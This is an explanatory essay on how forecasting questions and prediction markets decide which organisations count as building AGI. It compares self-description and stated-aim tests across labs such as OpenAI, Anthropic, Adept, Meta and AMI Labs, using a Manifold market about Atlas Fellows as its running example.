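# Which organisations count as building AGI? Definitions for forecasting questions and their resolution

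## Forecasting questions and the problem of the "AGI startup"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Some companies say openly that they are trying to build it. Others do similar research but describe it differently, and some organisations work on advanced AI mainly to make it safe. People who forecast AI development often ask how many "AGI labs", "AGI startups" or "companies trying to build AGI" there will be by some date, how much money they will raise, and who will found them. No official register of such organisations exists, so each question needs its own rule for which ones it covers. Whether an organisation counts as an AGI builder depends on that rule, so the choice of rule can change the answer.

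### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question asks about a future event precisely enough that people can check the answer later. It usually takes the form "Will X happen by date Y?", and forecasters reply with a probability. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores such forecasts, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. People probably care about the collapse, but Metaculus prefers to ask what score the country will get in a particular year's *Freedom in the World* report, because anyone can look up the score.

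A question's resolution criteria are the written rules for what would make it resolve YES, NO or to a number. The resolver is the person, panel or platform that applies those rules and declares the outcome, and this declaration is the resolution. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. If two people read them carefully but understand the question differently, one will probably score poorly through no fault of their own, and the pooled forecast will combine answers to two different questions.

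Platforms differ on who resolves a question. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a public question. They can also declare it "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if one of its assumptions has failed. In both cases, no one is scored. On Manifold, where anyone can set up a question, the person who wrote it decides how it resolves. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, that person may use their own judgement, and moderators overturn a ruling only in exceptional circumstances.

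Manifold is a prediction market where users trade shares in outcomes using a play currency called mana. A YES share pays one mana if the question resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO. If a share costs 0.50 mana and a trader thinks the true chance of YES is 60%, the trader expects to gain 0.10 mana per share on average and so has a reason to buy. Buying pushes the price up, while traders who think the price is too high push it down. The price therefore works as a rough collective probability, with 0.75 mana corresponding to 75%.

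For questions about AGI builders, it matters a good deal that shares pay out on the resolver's ruling. Strictly, the price is the probability that the resolver will declare YES. That is nearly the same as the probability of the event when the criteria are clear, but if they are vague, traders are also betting on how one person will read a phrase.

### AGI and general-purpose AI

The term "AGI" in "AGI startup" has no agreed definition. Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) traces the research field to a 2006 book of the same name edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Researchers in the field added the "G" to distinguish their work from AI built for single problems. Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead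 requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten areas of cognition such as reasoning and memory. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list eight definitions in current use and stress how much the choice can change a forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

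There is also no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same as a personal view. The same paper notes that neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold. Many definitions come from the companies that build the models, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes, and each company tends to fit the definition to what its own model does best. Two firms that both say they are building AGI may therefore mean quite different things.

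General-purpose AI is AI that can be used for many different tasks, without necessarily matching people at all of them. The European Union's AI Act gives the term a legal definition. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the definition's central condition, that a model be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and contrasts such models with one trained only to spot faulty parts on a production line. The definition doesn't mention human-level ability. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and level of intelligence as two separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely produce coherent text.

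In practice, the terms "general-purpose AI" and "AGI" overlap, even though they are distinct enough on paper. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, holds that AGI arrived once models mastered language. On that view, anyone who trains a general-purpose language model is already building AGI. Older usage also blurs the distinction. Wang describes the mid-2000s revival from which the AGI field grew as a call for research on "general-purpose systems". So a company that writes "general-purpose AI" in its plans may be aiming for something less than AGI, or it may be using a different term for AGI.

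### The Atlas Fellow market

A small Manifold market has nearly all of these difficulties. The Atlas Fellowship was a scholarship and summer programme for talented high school students. It offered optional teaching on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and had a million-dollar fund for projects the students wanted to launch. It took in about 230 fellows in 2022 and 2023 and then closed, according to *Will ≥20 Atlas Fellows be actively working on ambitious projects*, a separate Manifold market about the same people. The pool of possible founders is therefore fixed.

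Manifold's *Will an Atlas Fellow launch an AGI startup worth >$1 million* resolves YES if, by 2030, at least one fellow has co-founded "a startup that identifies as working towards building artificial general intelligence", human-level intelligence "or similar concepts", and the startup has a credible valuation of at least $1 million.

A startup that has raised even a modest round from investors will often meet that last condition. Membership of the fellowship is on record, although one commenter asked where to find a list. The words "identifies as" cause most of the difficulty, because they make the outcome depend on how founders choose to describe their company. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against criteria that depend on someone using particular words, unless those words have a formal or well-defined meaning.

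The market's author seems to have anticipated the problem and added examples. To the author's knowledge, four organisations said they were trying to build AGI: DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Adept AI, a startup that set out to build AI able to operate ordinary software. The author would also include Meta AI, the research arm of Facebook's parent company, because of a research agenda by Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist. The author "probably wouldn't" count four others: Google Brain, at the time one of Google's main AI research groups; Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, two nonprofits that work on AI safety; and Conjecture, a London startup with a safety focus.

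The first commenter to challenge the list, around the start of 2023, asked why it left out Google Brain. Someone, apparently the market's author, replied that Google's "Introducing Pathways", a description of its plans for a single AI system that could handle many tasks, "comes close to aiming for AGI". The respondent added that an intention to develop general-purpose AI does not imply an intention to build AGI. Google Brain therefore stayed off the list, although the respondent conceded that "in practice, their research does substantively work towards AGI".

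About a year later, a commenter asked whether the market would resolve YES if an Atlas Fellow co-founded a marketplace for AI chips but never explicitly said that the aim was to help others build AGI. No answer appears in the thread. The commenter evidently suspected that an explicit statement might make the difference, which is reasonable under the "identifies as" wording. A chip marketplace that stated this aim would have at least an argument for counting, while the same business without the statement would have almost none.

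Around April 2024 another comment told the author that the market "should resolve yes". It gave no reason and named no company.

In a copy of the Manifold page from 28 February 2025, the market was still open at 92%, the same price as in a copy from 20 September 2024. A trader who was certain of YES could stake 92 mana to win 8, but many people would pass up a return of just under 9% that might not arrive until 2030. The price therefore doesn't imply an 8% chance that no fellow will found such a company. Some of the missing eight points may reflect the wait, some doubt about the fellows, and some doubt about what the author would accept as an AGI startup.

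The market could also have ended without resolving YES or NO. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify criteria that turn out too vague, and moderators may cancel a market if its creator has gone inactive and its criteria are vague. Cancelling returns the traders' mana and leaves the question unanswered.

The forum post *Types of specification problems in forecasting* observes that most questions turn out to be ambiguous only in edge cases. But a distant deadline gives circumstances more time to change in ways the wording doesn't cover. In this case they changed quickly, because in April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, which put one of the author's excluded organisations inside the first of the included ones.

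### Three tests in one short list

The criteria mention only how a startup identifies itself, but the author's examples also rely on other grounds. The author includes DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Adept because of what they call themselves, but includes Meta AI because of what a research agenda proposes, without claiming that Meta AI described itself as building AGI. The author excludes Google Brain because its published plans fall just short, and mentions the research itself without letting it change the verdict. The author gives no reasons for the other three exclusions.

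Separated out, these are three different tests:

- **Self-description test:** an organisation counts if it says it is building AGI.
- **Stated-aim test:** an organisation counts if its published research aims amount to building AGI, whatever words it uses.
- **Actual-work test:** an organisation counts if what it does (the models it trains, the computing power it uses, the research it carries out) meets a set standard, whatever it says.

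Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term "AGI" came into use, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that the label split the field arbitrarily. It separated people explicitly pursuing a machine that could do everything humans can from everyone else, whose aims were supposedly frivolous. Yet some of those other researchers' narrow projects, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence. If Bryson is right, researchers' stated goals were a poor guide to who was making progress towards AGI.

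For a company founded by someone just out of school, the choice of test could easily decide how the market resolves. A three-person startup can pass the self-description test on its first day by calling itself an AGI lab. To pass the stated-aim test, it would need a research plan that others could read and judge. It would probably fail an actual-work test with a high threshold for computing power for years, even if it were valued far above $1 million.

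## Counting organisations that say they are building AGI

The self-description test counts an organisation as building AGI if it says it is. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey of experts on how AI companies should manage risk, used almost the same test. It defined "AGI labs" as "organizations that have the stated goal of building AGI" and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also included Microsoft and Meta because they "conduct similar research", such as training very large models.

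The list therefore has five companies, three included for what they say and two for what they do. Mixing the criteria probably did little harm to the survey, which asked 51 experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. Its authors thought most of the practices would also suit other developers of increasingly general AI. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at Microsoft or Meta; the other 18 stayed anonymous. But someone counting AGI labs in 2023 would get three using the definition alone and five using the full list.

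### Speakers, words and dates

To apply the test exactly, a resolver needs to know who may speak for the organisation, which words count, when someone must have said them, and how long they stay valid.

An organisation commits itself most clearly in a charter, a mission statement or a filing with a regulator. Remarks by its chief executive are nearly as good as evidence if they describe the company's plans, but weaker if they are opinions about AI. Greg Brockman's remark that AGI had arrived counts as an opinion. Employees are a poor source because a big company has thousands of them, and if one engineer's post were enough, almost any firm in the industry could qualify. Investors have a financial interest in how a company looks, and their descriptions can differ from the company's own.

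The strictest rule on wording accepts only "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence". It is easy to apply but misses organisations that use another term for the same thing. Schuett and colleagues list "strong AI", "superintelligence" and "transformative AI" as related terms, and note that OpenAI had recently used "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" as a simpler definition than the one in its charter. Some definitions are based on economic outcomes rather than abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mentions one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires 10% annual growth of the world economy.

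A looser rule could accept any phrase the speaker uses to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. "Human-level AI" and "superintelligence" would normally pass. "General-purpose AI" would not, unless the speaker explained that they meant something stronger than usual. "Powerful AI" might or might not pass, which matters a great deal for whether Anthropic counts.

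Whether an organisation counts depends on what it says it will do, as well as on how AGI is defined. In *Who's Involved?*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, lists eight companies that "have explicitly stated they intend to develop AGI". They are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some of the supporting quotations are weaker than that description. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, is confident that better models and more computing power will "propel us closer to achieving AGI". DeepSeek, in a note to other developers, mentioned "our shared AGI goals". Almost any advance in AI might bring AGI closer, so a strict resolver would want the company to say that it intends to build AGI itself.

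Companies can change their goals, so the result may depend on which date a question uses. A question with a 2030 deadline could be resolved by what a startup said when it was founded, at any time before the deadline, or on the deadline itself. The Atlas Fellow market uses the present tense, requiring a startup that "identifies as" working towards AGI, but doesn't specify whether the startup must still do so when the market resolves. If one old statement is enough, the number of AGI builders can fall only when a company closes.

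A workable test might count an organisation on a given date if, within the previous two years, it has said in official documents or through its chief executive that it aims to build AGI, or AI described as matching people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and has not since dropped that aim. The two-year limit is arbitrary, but the test needs some limit. It should also count organisations that say they have already built AGI. Otherwise, a company would stop qualifying on the day it announced success.

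### OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI counts under almost any version of this criterion. In its 2018 charter, it promised to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", though it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. According to Aguirre, the company's original mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and in more recent documents, as of about early 2025, this became "build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is safe and benefits all of humanity". The older wording alone would have left a little room for doubt, because an organisation could try to ensure that AGI benefits everyone by lobbying governments, without training any models.

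DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, traces the aim back to the company's sale to Google in 2014. In a remark that Aguirre quotes, he says part of the agreement was that DeepMind would keep "pushing forward research into general AI, or sometimes called AGI". By early 2023 the company's stated mission was to "solve intelligence, developing more general and capable problem-solving systems, known as AGI". Research into AGI isn't quite the same as building it, but the word "developing" is enough to count DeepMind for most purposes.

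When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, its website gave the company's goal as understanding the true nature of the universe, but Musk said, "The overarching goal of xAI is to build a good AGI". A rule would have had to accept statements by the chief executive, and not only the website, to include xAI.

SpaceX now owns xAI, and it is unclear whether the AGI builder is SpaceX, a rocket company that also owns an AI lab, or only the division that used to be xAI. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, lists Musk as chief executive on its cover, so the person who stated xAI's aim still speaks for the organisation that contains it. A question about how many organisations are building AGI would count one in either case. But a question about how much money AGI builders have raised could have very different answers,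 because SpaceX's share sale would count in full if the builder is SpaceX and perhaps not at all if it is only the former xAI.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders came largely from OpenAI, and most lists of AGI labs include the company, but its own statements make it much harder to classify. When it announced its first big funding round in May 2021, Anthropic (2021) said its goal was research that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". The announcement never mentions AGI, and "more general" could describe a modest improvement on existing models.

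Schuett and colleagues ran into the problem two years later. Their paper named Anthropic among the companies with the stated goal of building AGI. *New Survey*, a blog post by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues about the same survey, explained in a footnote that Anthropic did not use the term "AGI" in its public communication and mainly wrote of "frontier models" or "transformative AI systems", but that it "is generally considered to pursue the goal of building AGI". Anthropic itself had not stated that goal, so by Schuett and colleagues' own definition, the footnote is a reason to leave the company out, or at least to group it with Microsoft and Meta.

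Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later explained the choice of words. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he called AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype" and preferred "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei* reproduces the passage.

Aguirre's list nevertheless includes Anthropic. According to the entry, Amodei dislikes the term AGI but expects powerful AI perhaps as early as 2026, and many people would agree that he means something equivalent. The entry also says that he "did not explicitly say that he wants to build it", which is hard to reconcile with a list of companies that have explicitly stated that intention. The list's heading also allows inclusion based on companies' answers to a 2024 survey by the Future of Life Institute, but Anthropic's entry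 doesn't cite one.

More recent statements follow the same pattern. Amodei (2026) again wrote about "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time about its risks, and warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". In September 2026 he argued for slowing down before models reach "critical levels of capability" (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). These predictions and warnings imply that somebody will build such systems, and a reader would naturally assume that Anthropic means to be among them, but they don't say that building them is the company's aim.

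In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The notice of the filing, Anthropic (2026), carries a short mission statement about AI's "vast impact on the world" and describes the company as dedicated to "securing its benefits and mitigating its risks". AGI doesn't appear in it. In the filing itself, Anthropic goes further and tells investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. After a close reading, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems.

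A company that plans for recursive self-improvement is hardly less ambitious than one that says it is building AGI, but recursive self-improvement is a process and AGI is a level of ability. A resolver who counted Anthropic because of that plan would be inferring an aim that the company hasn't put into words, and that inference belongs under the stated-aim test. Anthropic fails a literal reading of the self-description test. It probably passes if "powerful AI" counts as a synonym for AGI and the resolver also accepts that a company has in effect said it is building a technology when its chief executive keeps predicting that technology and the company sells ever stronger versions of it.

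### Adept

In Adept's April 2022 launch announcement on Business Wire, its chief executive, David Luan, called transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, the biggest recent step towards general intelligence. But he argued that "true general intelligence requires Transformers that can act", and Adept was training one to use every software tool that people use. In its launch post, Adept called this "the most practical and safest path to general intelligence", but also described its models as "much narrower in scope" than giant models that generate language or make decisions on their own.

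Luan used "general intelligence" fairly loosely. Cloud Wars, a business technology site, reported that to him it meant being able to do anything you can put into words. Adept's post about its first model gave the standard as "anything a human can do in front of a computer", as quoted in *ACT-1 Transformer for Actions*. That covers a great deal of intellectual work, and a resolver could reasonably accept it as a description of AGI. The company wrote "general intelligence", while its investor, the venture capital firm Greylock, used "AGI" in the title of its article about backing Adept, *A Human Centric Path to AGI*.

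The Atlas Fellow market's author lists DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Adept as self-declared AGI builders. In the statements above, only DeepMind and OpenAI use the term "AGI". Anthropic and Adept qualify only because the market also accepts "similar concepts".

In June 2024, Luan, several other co-founders and part of the team left for Amazon, which also licensed Adept's technology. Adept said that continuing with its original plan to build both general intelligence and a product for businesses would have required a lot of fundraising, so it would focus on the product. The company still existed, and its launch post still accurately recorded its original intentions, but it had dropped the part of the plan that made it an AGI builder.

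A rule that accepts any past statement would keep counting Adept for as long as the company survived. A rule with a two-year limit and a clause for abandoned aims would stop counting it in the middle of 2024. Amazon wouldn't automatically take Adept's place, because hiring people who once said they were building general intelligence isn't the same as Amazon saying so itself. But the team they joined had "AGI" in its name, so a resolver would have to decide whether a team's name counts as a statement by a company as large as Amazon.

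### Two newer startups

According to Roytburg (2025), in *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk*, Sapient Intelligence's founders, William Chen and Guan Wang, are confident that their model will be the first to achieve AGI. Chen called AGI "the holy grail of AI", predicted an AI smarter than humans and said, "we hope that we're going to be the first one to make that happen". A strict resolver might still want the claim on the company's website, because the clearest statement of it is the reporter's paraphrase of the founders.

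In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, calls the startup, founded in 2025, the "young person's AGI lab". He puts the phrase in quotation marks himself, without saying whose it is. Sequoia's profile page, *Flapping Airplanes*, instead describes the company as a research lab "devoted to solving the data efficiency problem", the problem that AI models need vastly more training data than people do. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the founders want systems that learn more like humans, and that they estimate people to be 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models.

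Solving data efficiency is a narrower aim than building AGI. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person might well be a big step towards AGI, as Cahn evidently thinks, but a company could achieve that efficiency and still be far from AGI. Until its founders say they are building AGI, Flapping Airplanes counts only under a rule that accepts investors' descriptions of the companies they fund.

The table applies three versions of the rule to the statements above.

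| Organisation | Its own leaders or documents say "AGI" | They say "AGI" or an equivalent | Anyone says it, including investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sapient Intelligence | Yes, if a reporter's paraphrase is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Adept, 2022 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adept, after June 2024 | No | No | Only on old statements |
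| Anthropic | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Flapping Airplanes | No | No | Yes |

### Arguments over the test

The main advantage of the self-description test is that it is easy to apply. A resolver can often settle a case in a few minutes by searching a company's website and its chief executive's interviews. In the literal version, the resolver doesn't have to decide what AGI is or whether the company's approach could work, so people who disagree on those questions can still agree on whether the company has said it is building AGI.

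This approach also relies on what founders say they intend, and they usually know their own intentions better than outsiders do. The prototype that made Sapient's founders confident had just 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That is tiny compared with the big labs' models, and a threshold based on model size would exclude the company. Yet its founders seem to want AGI as much as anyone at OpenAI does. A forecaster interested in young founders' ambitions, as whoever created the Atlas Fellow market may have been, would want to count them.

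However, anyone can write "we are building AGI" on a website, and later surveys of the field found projects that claimed the aim but showed no sign of activity. Considering where a claim appears partly addresses this problem. A false statement in a share-offering document can lead to lawsuits, so a claim made there deserves more weight than one made on a podcast. But companies write these documents cautiously. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic wanted its filing to convey a grand mission and also to sound as much as possible like a normal company. An AGI aim stated in such a document is therefore good evidence, but its absence may only be the result of lawyers reviewing the text.

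Claiming to build AGI can also bring in money. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies such as OpenAI revived interest in AGI in the 2010s, and that the term later became, in the journalist Brian Merchant's words, "central to their marketing efforts". Investors use the term as a selling point too. Cahn contrasts a "profit motive" in AI with an AGI motive, and presents Flapping Airplanes, which has raised $180 million, as a pure example of the AGI motive. If investors reward the label, startups will adopt it whatever they are working on, and the count will partly measure how fashionable the term is. Defenders of the test can reply that a startup that raises a lot of money by promising AGI has a strong reason to attempt it. That seems right for some companies, but the money could just as well fund years of work on data efficiency. Other companies have reasons to avoid the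 label, which lowers the count.

In a prediction market, someone might even make the claim to trigger a resolution. Suppose a YES share in a market like the Atlas Fellow one costs 0.40 mana, and a fellow whose startup already meets the valuation condition buys 1,000 shares for 400 mana. The fellow then adds a sentence about AGI to the company's website. If the market resolves YES, the shares pay 1,000 mana, a profit of 600. Few people would bother for play money, but a market that paid cash would give them a real incentive. The criteria can make this harder by requiring the company to keep up the claim for, say, six months. Customers, recruits and investors would read it, and a founder who didn't mean it would have to explain it to them.

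The test's treatment of organisations that avoid the word "AGI" is harder to fix. Most people in the field will think a test for AGI builders is broken if it leaves out Anthropic, and the obvious fix is to accept synonyms. But somebody then has to judge whether "powerful AI" means AGI, whether predicting it amounts to planning it, and whether "general intelligence" in front of a computer is general enough. The test was attractive because it was easy to apply and people could agree on the results, and each of these judgements weakens both advantages.

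## Stated research aims that do not mention AGI

Under the stated-aim test, a resolver reads an organisation's published research plans and asks what the finished system could do if they succeeded. If that amounts to AGI, the organisation counts, even if it never uses the term or dislikes it. For Anthropic, the resolver would no longer have to decide whether "powerful AI" is a synonym for AGI, but would have to decide what a plan for AI systems that make better AI systems is ultimately meant to produce.

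Few companies consider whether they count as building AGI when they write their plans. Many promise something like "general-purpose AI" without saying whether the system should match people at every task or only handle many tasks.

### From many tasks to all of them

A resolver who counts a plan for general-purpose AI as an aim to build AGI has to infer the system's range, its level of ability and the organisation's intentions.

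The number of tasks a model can do doesn't show how wide its range is. A translation system that covers 1,001 languages handles 1,001 × 1,000 = 1,001,000 directions of translation, and someone could count each as a separate task, even though the system couldn't plan a holiday. To count a model that can do a million tasks as AGI, the resolver has to infer that the tasks cover nearly all intellectual work, or that the model could learn whatever is missing.

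Stated research aims often don't specify how capable the system should be. A model that writes poems, contracts and software badly is still general-purpose by most definitions. An AGI aim also requires the system to do these things about as well as people, and a plan to build "more capable" AI doesn't commit an organisation to that.

An AI lab can make progress towards AGI without intending to build it. Similarly, a battery company's research may bring electric airliners closer, and its engineers may know this, but the company isn't trying to build an airliner.

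Resolution also depends on how sure the resolver has to be. If a plan must logically imply AGI, almost no plan qualifies unless it mentions human-level ability. If AGI only has to be the most likely reading, the resolver can also consider what the lab's leaders have said elsewhere. The Atlas Fellow market doesn't specify a standard.

### LeCun's path to human-level AI

The market's author counted Meta AI because of a research agenda by Yann LeCun, set out most fully in his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). LeCun begins by observing that an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need enormous amounts of human-labelled data and millions of simulated trials and are still less reliable. He attributes the difference to people having a world model, an internal model of how the world works, long before they learn to drive.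 They can predict what happens to a car that takes a bend too fast, so they don't have to try it.

The system he proposes has six modules. If it is driving towards a junction, the configurator sets up the other modules for the task, and the perception module estimates the current state of the road. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as holding speed and then braking. The world model predicts what would follow, including the possibility that another car ignores its stop sign. The cost module then rates how bad each predicted outcome would be as a single number. This number combines a fixed "intrinsic cost" for things like damage to the machine with a trainable critic's estimate of intrinsic costs further ahead. A short-term memory stores states and costs. The actor adjusts its proposal to make the predicted cost as low as it can, then carries out the first action.

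The world model is the hardest part to build. Predicting every detail of a video would waste effort on things like the position of each leaf on a roadside tree. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), converts two consecutive stretches of video into abstract summaries and learns to predict the later summary from the earlier one. Several stacked JEPAs could plan at different levels of detail. A robot making crêpes could decide to mix the batter before pouring it, and leave the exact hand movements until later.

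LeCun's plan covers a wide range of tasks, because the configurator adapts a single world model to each task as it comes up, without needing a list in advance. He is less direct about how capable the machines should be. He wants them to "learn more like animals and humans", and reports a widely held opinion that current AI has less common sense than a house cat. A machine with a cat's common sense would have been a remarkable achievement in 2022, but it would not have qualified as AGI.

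Later in the paper, though, he discusses rival "potential paths towards human-level intelligence" and argues that making language models bigger won't be enough to get there. Almost three months earlier, LeCun (2022) had used the same chart of what infants learn at what age to introduce a talk titled *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*. Meta AI's blog post previewing the paper, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), also presents the plan as a vision for "building human-level AI". Together, these sources strongly suggest that the plan aims for at least human-level AI.

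LeCun acknowledges that he doesn't know whether stacked JEPAs can learn the right concepts from video. He also calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal because he can't specify how it would break a complex task into subgoals. These gaps affect whether the plan would work, but they don't affect the stated-aim test, which depends only on the plan's purpose.

### LeCun's objection to "AGI"

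LeCun has long rejected the term "AGI", but that alone doesn't settle whether to count him as building it. In a May 2022 post, reported in The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, he wrote that "there is no such thing as AGI" because even humans are specialised, but that human-level AI "may be a useful goal". In a February 2025 talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that at Meta they called their goal "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI, because human intelligence is too specialised to be called "general".

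LeCun appears to object to the term "AGI" but share most of the goal. In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) had no doubt that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains. Commenters in the LessWrong forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* pointed out that such a machine would meet most people's definition of AGI. One suggested that a reasonable version of his position would be a "purely terminological complaint".

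A more recent paper that LeCun co-wrote makes the disagreement look slightly larger than that. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It should also be able to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, without requiring it to master all human tasks at once. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and don't think one AI should both work out how proteins fold and do the laundry.

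Suppose a system of this kind could become a better accountant than any human in a week, and then needed another week to become a better lawyer. It would not qualify as AGI under a definition that requires it to do everything as soon as it is switched on, but it would easily qualify under one based on learning ability. It is also unclear whether a collection of specialists is one AI. But the aim covers everything people can do, at a level above people, so a resolver would struggle to justify excluding it as too narrow.

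Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that human brains are extremely general because they could in principle learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. A resolver doesn't need to settle this argument, because most forecasting questions about AGI concern the tasks people can do, whether or not that range counts as "general".

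### One scientist and a whole company

LeCun's agenda therefore passes the test, but the market's author counted Meta AI, and it's less clear that LeCun was speaking for anyone but himself. He calls the paper a statement of "my vision" and lists New York University above Meta among his affiliations. By contrast, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, signed his review of Google's research from the same year, *Themes from 2021 and Beyond* (Dean, 2022), "on behalf of the entire Google Research community".

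Meta's behaviour also suggests that the agenda was only one of the approaches it was pursuing. The company developed Llama, a family of large language models, while its chief AI scientist repeatedly said that scaling up such models would never lead to human-level AI.

However, Meta has adopted the plan to some extent, because it has paid for research based on it. Meta AI published the preview on its own site and called it "our research vision", although it also referred to "LeCun's vision". It said that LeCun and other Meta AI researchers looked forward to exploring the open problems, and they did. In June 2025, the V-JEPA 2 paper described training a version of JEPA for video on more than a million hours of internet video. With less than 62 hours of additional robot footage, the model could plan movements for robot arms in labs that were not in its training data.

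A sensible rule would be to attribute a scientist's agenda to an organisation if the organisation has published it as its own and has put people to work on it. By that rule, Meta AI counted from 2022. The case for Meta as a whole was much weaker, because its main business was social networks and one research division's hopes for the next few decades didn't determine the company's aims. The market's author named only Meta AI.

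### Meta and AMI now

In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said, "Our long term vision is to build general intelligence", in a statement that Aguirre quotes. This made LeCun's agenda largely irrelevant to Meta's classification, because the chief executive was describing the company's plans and used the word "build". Since then, resolvers have been able to count Meta without having to interpret JEPA.

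In 2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, now the company's chief AI officer. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) traces the group to a phone call between Wang and Zuckerberg and puts Meta's bet on AI at more than $100 billion. The chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". A team's name is weak evidence of a company's aims, as with Adept's former staff at Amazon, but it is rather stronger evidence when combined with a bet of that size.

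Zuckerberg sets out Meta's current position in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which was covered in August 2026 in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (Mion, 2026). He expects people to be using "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within a few years, and Meta introduces the essay as its values for "building superintelligence for everyone". He argues that superintelligence will contribute most through invention, not automation. This does not quite fit definitions of AGI based on doing most paid work, but he is describing how people should use the system, and a system that far exceeds people at invention could probably do a great deal of ordinary work too. *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief again predicted superintelligence in November 2026, describing systems that would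 surpass top humans in science, problem-solving and technology. Meta passes the stated-aim test, and also the self-description test under any rule that accepts "superintelligence" or "general intelligence".

LeCun has taken his agenda to a new company, AMI Labs. According to dated headlines on *杨立昆*, a page about him on the Chinese technology site DoNews, he announced his departure from Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI in December. In March 2026 AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. LeCun is executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive.

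蕃新聞's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026) reports that LeBrun has publicly opposed using the term "AGI" and says the company doesn't chase labels. AMI therefore clearly fails a literal self-description test.

AMI's stated aims are more ambiguous. An early summary in Manifold's *Yann LeCun's new AI startup reaches $100M+ valuation by end of 2027?* describes research on AI that can "understand the physical world", remember, reason and plan complex sequences of actions. The summary doesn't specify a level of ability, and a good warehouse robot might do all of these things. AMI plans to work with companies in manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics, according to the encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, but doesn't expect a saleable product for around five years.

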